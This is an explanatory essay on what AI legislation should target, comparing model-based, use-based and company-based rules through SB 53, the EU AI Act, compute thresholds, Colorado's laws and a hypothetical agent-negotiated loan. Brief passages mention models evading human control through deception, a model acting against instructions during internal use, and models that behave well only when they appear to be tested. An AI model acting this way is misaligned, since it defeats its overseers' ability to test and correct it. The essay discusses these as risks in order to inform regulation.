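# What an AI law should regulate: models, uses, companies, people or the whole system

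## What an AI law can be aimed at

An AI law is a statute or regulation that governs how people build, sell or use artificial intelligence. Its drafters must decide what to regulate: the trained model at the core of an AI product, the model's uses, the company that develops it, the people who use it, or the whole system of models, software and people in which harm can arise. Each choice covers some harms and misses others. A rule for only the most powerful models would miss a crude hiring program that screens out older applicants. Regulating hiring programs would address that problem, but not the risk from a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

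Lawmakers have not agreed on what an AI law should regulate. In 2025, US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The bills deal with deepfakes, biased decision-making and rogue AI systems, among other subjects. The press calls all of them "AI legislation", which Curl and Rozenshtein say causes a lot of confusion.

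### From chips to the person affected

An AI product reaches the public through a chain of suppliers, which Curl and Rozenshtein divide into seven stages. The chain starts with companies that design and make specialised chips. Nvidia dominates chip design, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips. Cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon then rent out computing power from large data centres. Data suppliers collect text and images from the web, or pay people to label examples. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that computing power and data to train models.

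Other firms, and sometimes the developers, turn the models into products. For example, HireVue sells software for screening job applicants, and Cursor sells a tool for writing code. The sixth stage consists of platforms through which an AI system's digital output has effects elsewhere, such as a marketplace that ships the goods the system orders or a social network that spreads the video it makes. The last stage is the users, who may be individuals or institutions, such as a bank that relies on AI to approve loans.

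These stages are roles, and one company can fill several. Google rents out cloud computing, supplies data through YouTube, trains models at Google DeepMind and offers the Gemini application. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore advise lawmakers to regulate companies by the role they play in causing a harm. They also warn that rules early in the chain restrict beneficial uses along with harmful ones. A limit on chip sales constrains medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development, because all three use the same chips.

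The person harmed may have no role in the chain. A loan applicant, for example, does not build, sell or operate the bank's software, and may not know that the bank uses any.

### Models, systems, agents and the people behind them

A model consists of trained parameters and an architecture. The parameters are numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts. The architecture is the computational structure that uses those numbers to turn an input into an output. An AI system is one or more models together with an interface for inputs and outputs and any other software needed to make the system usable. Both definitions follow Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), who screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* to see how others had drawn the distinction. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and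 related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

A chatbot's parameters are part of the model, while the operator's standing instructions and any database the chatbot consults before answering are part of the system. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, makes much the same distinction. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Lawyers and engineers still disagree about exactly where to draw the line.

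Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or access to other models. A language model on its own only produces text. With scaffolding, that text can start a web search, be saved for later or be checked by a second model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the abilities and risks of powerful systems come increasingly from scaffolding and the computing power used to run the systems, as well as from the underlying models.

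An agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps with little human direction. The EU Act does not define the term. The European Commission's preliminary view is that it does not need to, because an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks and that firms can build into many products) and will usually have an interface, which makes it a system. The rules for both models and systems then apply.

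The developer is the organisation that trains a model. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses an AI system. Often a separate software firm builds that system on the developer's model.

(A warning about terminology: "deployer" changes its meaning from one text to the next. In the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so a bank that runs a lending system is one. Curl and Rozenshtein give the name "application deployer" to the software firm and count the bank among the end users. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most capable models, attaches the word to a different act again. There, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, which is something the developer does. The law's full text is in AGORA's *California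 SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI legislation.)

| Role | EU AI Act | Curl and Rozenshtein | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Model developer | Frontier developer, if the model is large enough |
| Builds a product on the model | Downstream provider | Application deployer | No term |
| Puts the product to work | Deployer | End user | No term |

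### Trigger, duty and addressee

People who argue about whether to "regulate models" or "regulate uses" are often arguing about three choices at once. The first is the trigger, the fact that brings someone or something under the law, such as a model's size, a use like lending or a company's revenue. The second is the duty, what the law requires once the trigger is met, such as publishing a document, testing a product or reporting an accident. The third is the addressee, the person or organisation that must perform the duty or pay for the harm. A legislature can set each separately, as California has done.

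The trigger in SB 53 is a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The law covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". If the developer's corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

Those duties fall on the company and mostly concern its conduct. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This broadly means the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the company assesses its models, protects unreleased model parameters from theft and governs itself internally. Only the state's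 Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents.

Suppose a clinic uses a system built on one of these models, and the system recommends a dose that injures a patient. SB 53 gives the patient no claim for the injury. It doesn't protect the clinic either, because its duties add to those in other laws and don't replace them. Whether the clinic has to pay depends on ordinary negligence law. Another California provision, published by Public.Law as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The clinic may still argue that the system was not the cause, or that no one could have foreseen the injury.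 If those arguments fail, the same case involves a law triggered by the model, a duty on a company and liability for the deployer.

Legislators can also change one of these parts without changing the others. In response to opposition to SB 53, California legislators narrowed the trigger for the heavier duties by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also lightened the duties by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Both changes appear in a California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025.

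One trigger can also create duties for two parties. According to the European Commission, the EU Act requires the company that provides an image or video generator to make its output detectable as artificial, and requires a deployer who uses the system to make a deepfake to disclose that AI generated it.

Keeping the three choices separate shows that some disagreements are smaller than they look. A critic who thinks training compute is a poor trigger may not object to the duty to publish a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan are close to that position. They criticize the compute trigger in an earlier California bill, set aside most other arguments about the bill, and say their preferred trigger would fit duties from light to strict.

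### How the question arose

The European Union first aimed its AI law at uses. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act with a technology-neutral definition of AI systems and rules that grew stricter with risk, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* timeline. The proposal banned some practices, placed stringent requirements on high-risk systems and limited transparency requirements on others, and classed the rest as low or minimal risk. For many systems, the risk category depended on the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider had in mind.

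General-purpose AI fitted this scheme badly because its providers sell it for no particular purpose. The first response came in November 2021, when Slovenia, which then chaired the negotiations among member-state governments, circulated a compromise text that would exclude general-purpose systems from the Act unless someone used them in combination with a high-risk application. The stated reason was that such systems should not count as having an intended purpose, according to the passage reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021).

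Lawmakers abandoned that position after ChatGPT was released. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, the arrival of large general-purpose models in the middle of the legislative process led them to add a regime for such models alongside the one for systems. A compromise text in a note from the Council of the EU (2023) would have identified the riskiest models by the computing power used to train them and their number of business users. The Act entered into force in August 2024 with both regimes.

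The Act applies in stages. Its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, according to the European Commission. The duties for listed high-risk uses, such as credit assessment, were due to apply in August 2026, but they were postponed by an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives the new date as 2 December 2027, with a longer extension for systems meant for public authorities.

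In the United States, the discussion of advanced AI started with models. In the summer of 2023, two Washington research centres held workshops on how a law might define "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Toner and Fist, who wrote up the results, noticed that the phrase could mean either models at the current cutting edge or models above some fixed level of risk. As the field advances, the second definition would come to include models far behind the best. They preferred the first, and cautioned that any frontier rules would deal with only a small fraction of the problems AI poses, because discrimination and disinformation, for example, do not mainly come from the most advanced systems.

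With two state bills, the argument then took its familiar form, between regulating models and regulating uses. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed that September, would have required developers of very large models to submit safety plans and take reasonable care against mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Texas's HB 1709, under active consideration until mid-March 2025, would have regulated uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat these bills as the standard examples of the two approaches. Supporters of use-based rules wanted developers to be free to experiment without licences and many technical standards, while supporters of model-based rules wanted the burden to fall on developers so that everyone else could use the technology as they saw fit.

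In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed that frontier AI rules should apply to large AI companies, and rejected both models and uses as the main basis for those rules. A company could fall under the law because of its total yearly spending on AI research, for instance, whatever the properties of any one model. Their proposal explicitly left out narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims. SB 53, which California enacted two months later, kept a trigger based on the model and added a test based on the company's revenue.

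### A loan that two agents negotiate

In a hypothetical lending case, a developer trains a general-purpose model. A software firm builds a lending agent on that model, with scaffolding that lets the agent read loan applications and negotiate terms. A lender runs the agent and is therefore its deployer.

Applicants come to the lender through a broker, which runs its own agent, built on a different model. The two agents bargain over the loan terms, and no person reads the exchange. Applicants from some districts get worse terms than the rest.

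## The case for regulating models

The unequal loan terms in the lending case depend on what the lender and the broker do with their agents. People who want the law to regulate models are mostly concerned about harms that depend much less on who uses the model. For example, if a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, it acquired that ability in training, and every product built on the model has it too unless someone blocks it.

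President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, addressed models that could make it much easier for non-experts to obtain biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Developers may not know in advance that a model will have such abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, gives a harmless example of an ability appearing suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but scores jumped once training passed about 2 × 10^22 operations.

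Some researchers think such jumps come from how the tests are scored. A test that gives credit only for exactly right answers can show a sudden leap even when the skill improved gradually. The article replies that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since people care about how often a self-driving car crashes. Whichever side is right, a developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do.

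The developer is also well placed to fix what the tests find, because it can correct a dangerous ability once, before thousands of firms build on the model. If the law left this to those firms, each would have to find the problem itself, and most have neither the model's parameters nor the staff to run the tests. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a regulator would have only a handful of developers to watch. Everyone else could use the models without asking permission, though ordinary law would still apply to what they did.

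### How to count training compute

Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be expensive and mostly pointless, so a model law needs a way to pick out the few that matter. The usual choice is training compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work, or four more operations. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and then only that fraction counts.)

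Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the EU's line of 10^25 and well below the 10^26 used in the United States.

The other method estimates compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. For example, 16,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 70 days perform about 3.9 × 10^25 operations, close to the Llama figure. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, argues that compute is unusually easy to check this way because a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model or data.

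Compute also indicates how much a model costs to train. Heim assumed, optimistically, that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour. At that price, and at the speed in the example above, 10^26 operations would cost about $125 million and 10^25 about $12.5 million, excluding staff. Both thresholds leave out nearly all university labs, but a well-funded startup could afford to reach the lower one.

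Developers could try to stay under a compute threshold by training with less compute, but Heim points out that they would usually get a less capable model. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, because a developer could lower a model's score on one test without reducing its general ability.

There is still no agreed standard for which operations to count when measuring the computing power used to train a model. According to the Institute for Law and AI's article, most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad collection of data. The EU's rules also count later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A model that used 9 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and data generation would be over the EU's threshold of 10^25, even though the usual estimate would put it under.

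Compute is a rough measure of danger, and better algorithms make it rougher. Heim therefore wants compute to trigger further scrutiny, not determine which rules apply. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes the same idea as a two-stage system. Developers above the compute threshold test their models for dangerous abilities, and the law restricts a model only if the tests find any.

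Governor Gavin Newsom had rejected this approach a month earlier, when he vetoed California's SB 1047. He asked whether the law should be based on a system's actual risks, regardless of how much computation went into it. Transformer answers that someone has to measure those risks, and without a threshold every startup would have to pay for the tests. Other proposed triggers, such as the number of users, are often known only after release. This is a good reply to critics who want no threshold, but it doesn't show that any particular number is right.

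### How the two lines came about

The 10^26 threshold comes from Biden's executive order. Companies training a model above it had to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The order was meant to cover future models. According to Heim, no publicly known model had reached the general threshold by April 2024, though one appeared to have passed the biological one.

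President Trump revoked the order after taking office in 2025, but California's SB 53 still uses the same number. Later in 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal law with a compute trigger and a much heavier duty. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

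The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 with a compute threshold ten times lower than the American one. As a result, Llama 3.1 fell under the EU's strictest model rules, but the executive order would not have covered it.

### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU has two levels of duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. At the basic level, a provider must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The second level is for models with "systemic risk", which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm from what the most capable models can do.

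A model that passes 10^25 operations is presumed to belong in the second level. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, points out that developers reserve computing power long before they use it. The second condition can therefore make the notice due while the model is still in training.

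A provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it must submit arguments with its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The burden of proof is on the provider, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official guidelines. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays in the second level, although the provider can ask for a reassessment later. The Commission can also put a model there without notice from its provider, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, according to the copy of the Act kept by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Compute is therefore only the default test, and a dangerous model below the compute threshold can still face the stricter rules.

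Article 55, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, requires the provider of a second-level model to evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect both the model and the computers that hold it from attack. Until an official technical standard exists, providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which calls for a written safety framework and a report on each model.

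The Commission can change the compute figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and member states can block. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. Heim thinks including hardware is a mistake. Better hardware makes 10^25 operations cheaper, but it doesn't make a model trained with that many operations more dangerous. Better algorithms, by contrast, let a developer train a more capable model with the same number of operations.

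The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing one.

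### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime for advanced models. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations, which independent verification organisations would carry out. Developers could not release an advanced model without approval, and the government could block any model it found dangerous. States could keep stronger laws of their own.

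The main difference from the EU's approach is that, under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay unreleased if the regulator did nothing, whereas a European developer that has met its duties can go ahead. This would give the regulator far more control over a model that turns out to be dangerous, but a slow or understaffed regulator would also do far more harm by delaying one that is safe.

The proposal departs less from federal practice than it would have in 2024. In mid-2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their draft would have overridden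 state AI laws.

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues for mandatory rules because voluntary commitments bind only the companies that make them. Schiff also warns against regulation that locks in monopolies. Licensing could do this, because a large company can absorb months of delay more easily than a new one. A high threshold for licensing would protect most startups, but not one that is trying to catch up with the leaders.

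A rule that applies at release also comes too late for some dangers. A developer may use a model internally for months before selling it, and in that time someone could steal the model or it could act against its instructions. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would do this by placing government evaluators inside the companies.

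### If the developer publishes the parameters

Some developers, such as Meta with Llama 3.1, publish a model's parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. People can then run copies on their own computers and retrain them to remove the safeguards. A regulator can order the developer to take down the original, but the copies will remain. The objection is that a law regulating models therefore loses control of them when control matters most.

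One reply is that this is a reason to act before a model is published. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before they start training, so the law can require testing while only the developer has the model. The EU follows this logic. It exempts open-source models from some of the basic duties unless they pose systemic risk.

I think this reply works for a developer's own releases and for not much else, so the objection keeps some of its force.

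A developer in another country can publish a model without asking an American or European regulator. Retraining is also hard to cover with a compute threshold. SB 1047 would have treated a modified model as a new one only if the modification used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and removing safeguards takes far less.

The compute needed to produce a dangerous ability also falls over time. The Institute for Law and AI's article cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 about 30 months from now, and many more developers could then produce and publish it. The article argues that early scrutiny of the largest models gives other people time to prepare defences. That benefit is real but temporary, and its value depends on whether anyone uses the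 time. Transformer deliberately leaves open whether thresholds should eventually fall to keep up with smaller models.

### If publishing a model is speech

The other objection is specific to the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects computer source code. American courts are especially hostile to rules that require a speaker to get permission before speaking. A developer that wanted to publish its model's parameters could argue that the MONITOR Act imposes such a rule.

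The government's best precedent is probably *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Another appeals court agreed that code can be speech, but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A regulator could make the same argument about a model that finds and exploits software flaws. Parameters also have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does, since programmers write code partly for each other to read, and almost nobody can read billions of trained numbers.

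The argument is harder to make about a model that is dangerous because of the information in its output. If a regulator blocks a model because it would produce instructions for making a pathogen, the developer can reply that the government is objecting to the content of those instructions. It is uncertain how a court would decide such a case.

Disclosure duties can also be challenged as compelled speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful content. The court thought the requirement probably compelled speech. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, raises the possibility of a similar challenge to AI transparency rules. Duties to test a model and guard it against theft look safer because they regulate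 what a company does, not what it publishes. A court could strike down the publication rules in a law regulating models and leave those duties in force.

### The loan under a model law

Suppose the lender's model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and the broker's took 8 × 10^24. The lender's model is above both the EU and US thresholds, and the broker's is below both. The developer of the lender's model tests it for help with weapons and cyberattacks, secures the parameters and, under a law like the MONITOR Act, gets approval to release it. None of these steps involves checking whether applicants from some districts get worse loan terms.

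Transformer and Heim both support compute thresholds, but Transformer says they are poorly suited to racial bias, and Heim would leave many such harms to rules about uses. The cause may lie outside both models. An analysis by the California Assembly notes that automated decision systems often reproduce biases in historical data, and here that data could be the lender's loan records, which the developer has never seen. The two agents also bargain long after the developers have finished their tests.

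A law regulating models could help if the lender's model had itself learned to treat those districts as bad risks. Every other lender using the model might have the same problem, and the developer could correct it for all of them at once. But the developer would first have to look for the problem, and a law written to prevent catastrophes gives the developer no reason to look.

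## The case for regulating uses

People who want the law to regulate uses think that most harm from AI, like the unequal loan terms, happens in a particular setting, and that what counts as harm depends on the setting. It's fine for a model to invent a person for a children's story, but if it invents a precedent for a court filing, a client may lose the case.

Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, conclude that general-purpose models are poor targets for regulation. Older predictive systems were easier to regulate because a developer trained each one for a single task, so a rule about a credit-scoring model was in effect a rule about lending. A general-purpose model can score loan applicants, draft contracts and write code. These uses share little beyond the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute. Regulators can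 easily measure those properties but can learn little from them about any particular harm. Wang and Barocas call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Supporters of regulating uses also argue that a model is easier to test when its task is known. To test a credit-scoring model, an evaluator can hold back some past loans, have the model predict which borrowers repaid, and compare the predictions with what happened. Another evaluator with the same data should get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators give it questions about reasoning or language that may not resemble the work people use it for. Its behaviour also changes when a firm fine-tunes it or writes new instructions. An essay in Fortune (2026) adds that a test before release would have to cover every tool the system might use, including tools that don't exist yet.

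This argument is stronger for lending than for pathogens. To judge whether a model treats loan applicants fairly, an evaluator has to know how the lender will use it. When testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the evaluator looks for the most harmful thing the model can do for anyone, so its typical use matters much less.

Regulating uses also lets governments rely on existing regulators. American agencies were applying credit, housing and employment rules to predictive systems years before ChatGPT. HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records, is older than most medical AI, and according to Tech Policy Press it already affects how AI tools handle patient data. A new AI agency would have to learn each of these fields from scratch.

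Companies may also find a use rule harder to avoid. Wang and Barocas compare AI with genetically modified crops. The EU wrote its rules around one technique, recombinant DNA, and seed producers responded by using chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, a method that may be at least as risky. An AI developer could likewise look for a training method that stays below a compute threshold. A bank can't avoid a rule on lending decisions by switching to a different kind of model, although it can claim that the software doesn't influence the decision.

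### Rules on uses and rules on conduct

"Regulate uses" can mean setting rules on uses of AI or rules on conduct. A rule on uses imposes duties on anyone who applies AI to a listed purpose, even if nobody gets hurt. For example, a bank might have to tell applicants that software will score them. A rule on conduct bans an act, such as fraud or discrimination, whatever tool the person used, so it doesn't need to mention AI.

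a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, argues for rules on conduct. If someone injures another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and has no separate rules for how to make hammers. The firm argues that regulating how developers build models would burden small companies without changing whether a criminal who uses AI to commit fraud is liable.

Conduct rules don't require a list of uses or a definition of AI, and they create no new paperwork for honest businesses. But they usually take effect after the harm, and only if someone notices it and can prove it. A victim of AI fraud knows about the loss, but an applicant who gets a slightly worse loan may never know that other people got better ones. The notices and records that use rules require can provide the evidence for a discrimination claim, so the two kinds of rule work better together than a16z's hammer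 analogy implies.

### The EU's high-risk uses

The EU AI Act has many rules on uses. A company goes through roughly three steps to find out whether its system is high-risk.

The EU AI Act's definition of a high-risk system starts with EU product safety law, which requires an independent safety assessment for some products, including certain medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one.

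If the system doesn't qualify that way, the company compares the system's intended purpose with the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The compliance firm Secure Privacy notes that the list includes hiring tools and credit scoring. The credit entry covers loans to people, not companies, and excludes software that detects financial fraud.

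The last step is to check for an exemption. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and plays only a minor part in the decision. Article 6 of the Act, reproduced in EduVerse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, allows four kinds of minor part:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
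- spotting departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing a person's assessment
- preparing for an assessment.

A program that sorts loan documents by type could be exempt from the high-risk category, but no system that profiles people can be. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, including their finances, so a credit-scoring system will almost always be high-risk.

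The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, decides for itself whether the system is exempt. It has to document its reasons, which the authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept this arrangement but shortened the registration form.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training and test data, and check that data for bias. It must write technical documentation and instructions, and design the system so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it. The system must also meet standards of accuracy and security. Before the sale, the provider must confirm that the system meets the requirements, but for listed uses outside biometrics it does this check itself. After the sale, it must monitor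 how the system performs and report serious incidents. Deployers have fewer duties, including human oversight.

None of these duties applies yet. The amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply to the Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The regulation also took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules. The Commission will write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law instead.

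A further concession exempts systems already on sale when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. If a software firm sells one copy of a lending system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The concession spares firms from rebuilding products they have already sold, but it also rewards them for releasing systems early and leaving the design largely unchanged.

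### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The first law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which broadly means unlawful unequal treatment or impact caused by an AI system. Deployers would also have had to have a risk-management policy and write impact assessments.

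Technology companies objected to the cost, and many warned that businesses would avoid Colorado (Taft, *Colorado Act Legislation*). Legislators delayed the law until 30 June 2026. In April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both the law and its replacement, told CBS News that the first "was pretty aggressive". The governor signed the replacement two weeks after it was introduced, and only one senator voted against it (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

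The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies to a system if the system's output is more than a trivial factor in such a decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

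The law has a long list of exclusions, including spell-checkers, advertising and fraud prevention. It also excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or sets it up for these decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. This keeps most developers of general-purpose models outside the law unless they try to sell their models for these decisions.

A covered system leads to duties in the following order:

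1. The developer gives the deployer documentation on the system's intended uses, known limits and types of training data.
2. The deployer tells people that it uses the system. A prominent public notice is enough.
3. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what the decision was and what part the system played.
4. The person can then correct false personal data and ask a human to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

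The replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026), along with the risk policies and impact assessments (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Discrimination remains illegal under older state law, and using an automated system is no excuse. A court that finds discrimination divides the fault between the developer and the deployer, but the developer is liable only for uses that it intended or sold the system for. Colorado has therefore gone back to regulating discrimination as conduct, though it still regulates uses of AI by requiring notices and explanations.

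Enforcement may be weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before facing enforcement. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to the compliance company GLACIS (2026). Legislators set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the attorney general's department would need less than half of one extra employee's time.

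### Faults that begin in training

Some faults are hard for any deployer to find. For example, training might lead a model to give answers that testers will rate highly, whether or not they are true, or to behave well only when it appears to be being tested. A lender using that model would see fluent, sensible answers. Its duties would lead it to check for unfair loan decisions, and the model might pass that check.

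Rare faults are a problem even if the model isn't hiding anything. If a model seriously misleads someone in one conversation out of 100,000, a lender with 5,000 applications a year has about a 5 percent chance of encountering the fault that year. A developer whose model has 10 million conversations a day could find about 100 cases a day if it looked. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue more broadly that rules on uses may fail to address the most distinctive risks of frontier AI.

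Fortune's essay proposes continuous evaluation in real use instead of a single certificate before release. This would catch more faults than a one-off test, especially if deployers shared what they found. But people would still have to recognise the faults, and a deployer can't retrain a model it rents.

Wang and Barocas would allow rules on the technology itself where rules on uses are demonstrably impractical, where the harm is severe, plausible and due to the technology, and where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They discuss bioweapons and loss of control over advanced AI as possible cases. For bioweapons, they also want regulators to look at everything an attacker would need besides a model, such as laboratory equipment and biological materials. Screening orders for biological materials could stop an attacker no matter which model gave the advice.

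The EU has recently made a similar exception. The July amendments to its Act ban the sale of AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without consent, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. The ban applies from 2 December 2026. A provider can break the rule by selling a badly protected system, whatever its customers do with it. Wang and Barocas had suggested that such images might justify requiring filters in image generators.

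These exceptions are sensible, but anyone who proposes them accepts much of the objection. Someone has to examine the model to find out whether an exception covers it, and a law that regulates only uses doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so.

### Uses that nobody listed

A witness told Canada's parliament that no one could count all the uses of a system like ChatGPT (openparliament.ca). People might use it in health care today and in space exploration tomorrow. The witness compared regulating each use to a game of whac-a-mole, at least for the more extreme risks.

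A legislature needs to list only the uses where mistakes do serious damage. Colorado's list names areas of life, such as housing, so it would cover a new product for choosing tenants without an amendment. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III of the EU AI Act within the eight existing areas. Under the Act, a customer that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. The original provider has to help with information and technical access unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

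Regulating a list of uses works well for decisions about people, because the important ones are fairly well known, but it works poorly for harms that don't come from such decisions. For example, Wang and Barocas mention that AI coding assistants can introduce security flaws. Using one to write ordinary business software falls outside Annex III and Colorado's seven areas, even if thousands of companies install the software.

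### The cost to ordinary businesses

Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* points out that rules on uses can reach far more companies than rules on models, even though they may sound lighter. Texas's HB 1709, for example, would have required businesses that used AI in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, adopt a risk-management policy and write regular impact assessments. It exempted small businesses, but its idea of a "decision" was so broad that it was hard to tell which tools the bill covered.

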